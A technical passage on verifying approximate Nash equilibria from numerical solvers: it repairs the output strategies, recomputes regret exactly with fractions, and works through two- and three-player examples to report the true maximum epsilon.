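A user can measure the regret of a solver's answer directly, without relying on any of the bounds above:

1. Keep only the players' strategies. Discard the solver's values for best-response payoffs, joint probabilities and products.
2. Set negative probabilities to zero, then divide each player's probabilities by their sum.
3. Use the original payoff table to compute the expected payoff of every action and of the whole profile.
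4. For each player, subtract the profile's payoff from that of the best action. The largest difference is ε.

Suppose the solver returns the probabilities 0.6000004, 0.4000001 and −0.0000002, which add up to 1.0000003. Setting the last one to zero and dividing by the new sum gives 6000004/10000005, 4000001/10000005 and 0, which form a valid strategy. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program that works with fractions can convert the output exactly and do the rest of the check without rounding.

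The repair can change the regret, so it has to come first. Interior-point methods also tend to leave tiny positive probabilities on actions the players should not use. A user can try setting these to zero as well and keep whichever version has the lower regret.

The check is much easier than the search. A game with six players who each have six actions has 46,656 action profiles, and a program needs only a few passes through them. If exact fractions are too slow for a larger game, interval arithmetic gives a safe upper limit on ε.

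For two players, we can often remove the error completely. Suppose the output for Nash's two-player example is p = 0.2500003 and q = 0.3749998. Both players seem to mix, so we can solve the two indifference equations exactly. This gives p = 1/4 and q = 3/8, and the check finds a regret of exactly zero. If the solver's output suggests the wrong set of actions, the check will show this too.

The recomputed ε is more informative than the solver's status. A run that reaches its time limit may already have found an excellent profile, and an answer with the status "optimal" may have a large regret if the payoffs are in the millions. The reported ε should be the largest regret of any player. Černý and colleagues point out that the implementation of ADIDAS in OpenSpiel, a software library for games, reports the average over the players by default. If three players have regrets of 0, 0 and 0.03, the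 average is 0.01, but one player can still gain 0.03. Giving ε as a fraction of the payoff range also makes it easier to compare across games.

This check does not show whether there is a true equilibrium nearby, but in small games a separate calculation can. In the three-player game with the irrational equilibrium, the first and third players are indifferent if y = 1/(2 − z) and x = (2 − z)/3. The second player's advantage from A is then (1 − 3z − z²)/3, which is positive at z = 0.302 and negative at z = 0.303, so it is zero at some point in between. All three players are indifferent at that point, so it is an equilibrium. Its values of x and y are also within 0.001 of the rounded ones, so the rounded profile is close to a true equilibrium as well as being an approximate equilibrium itself.
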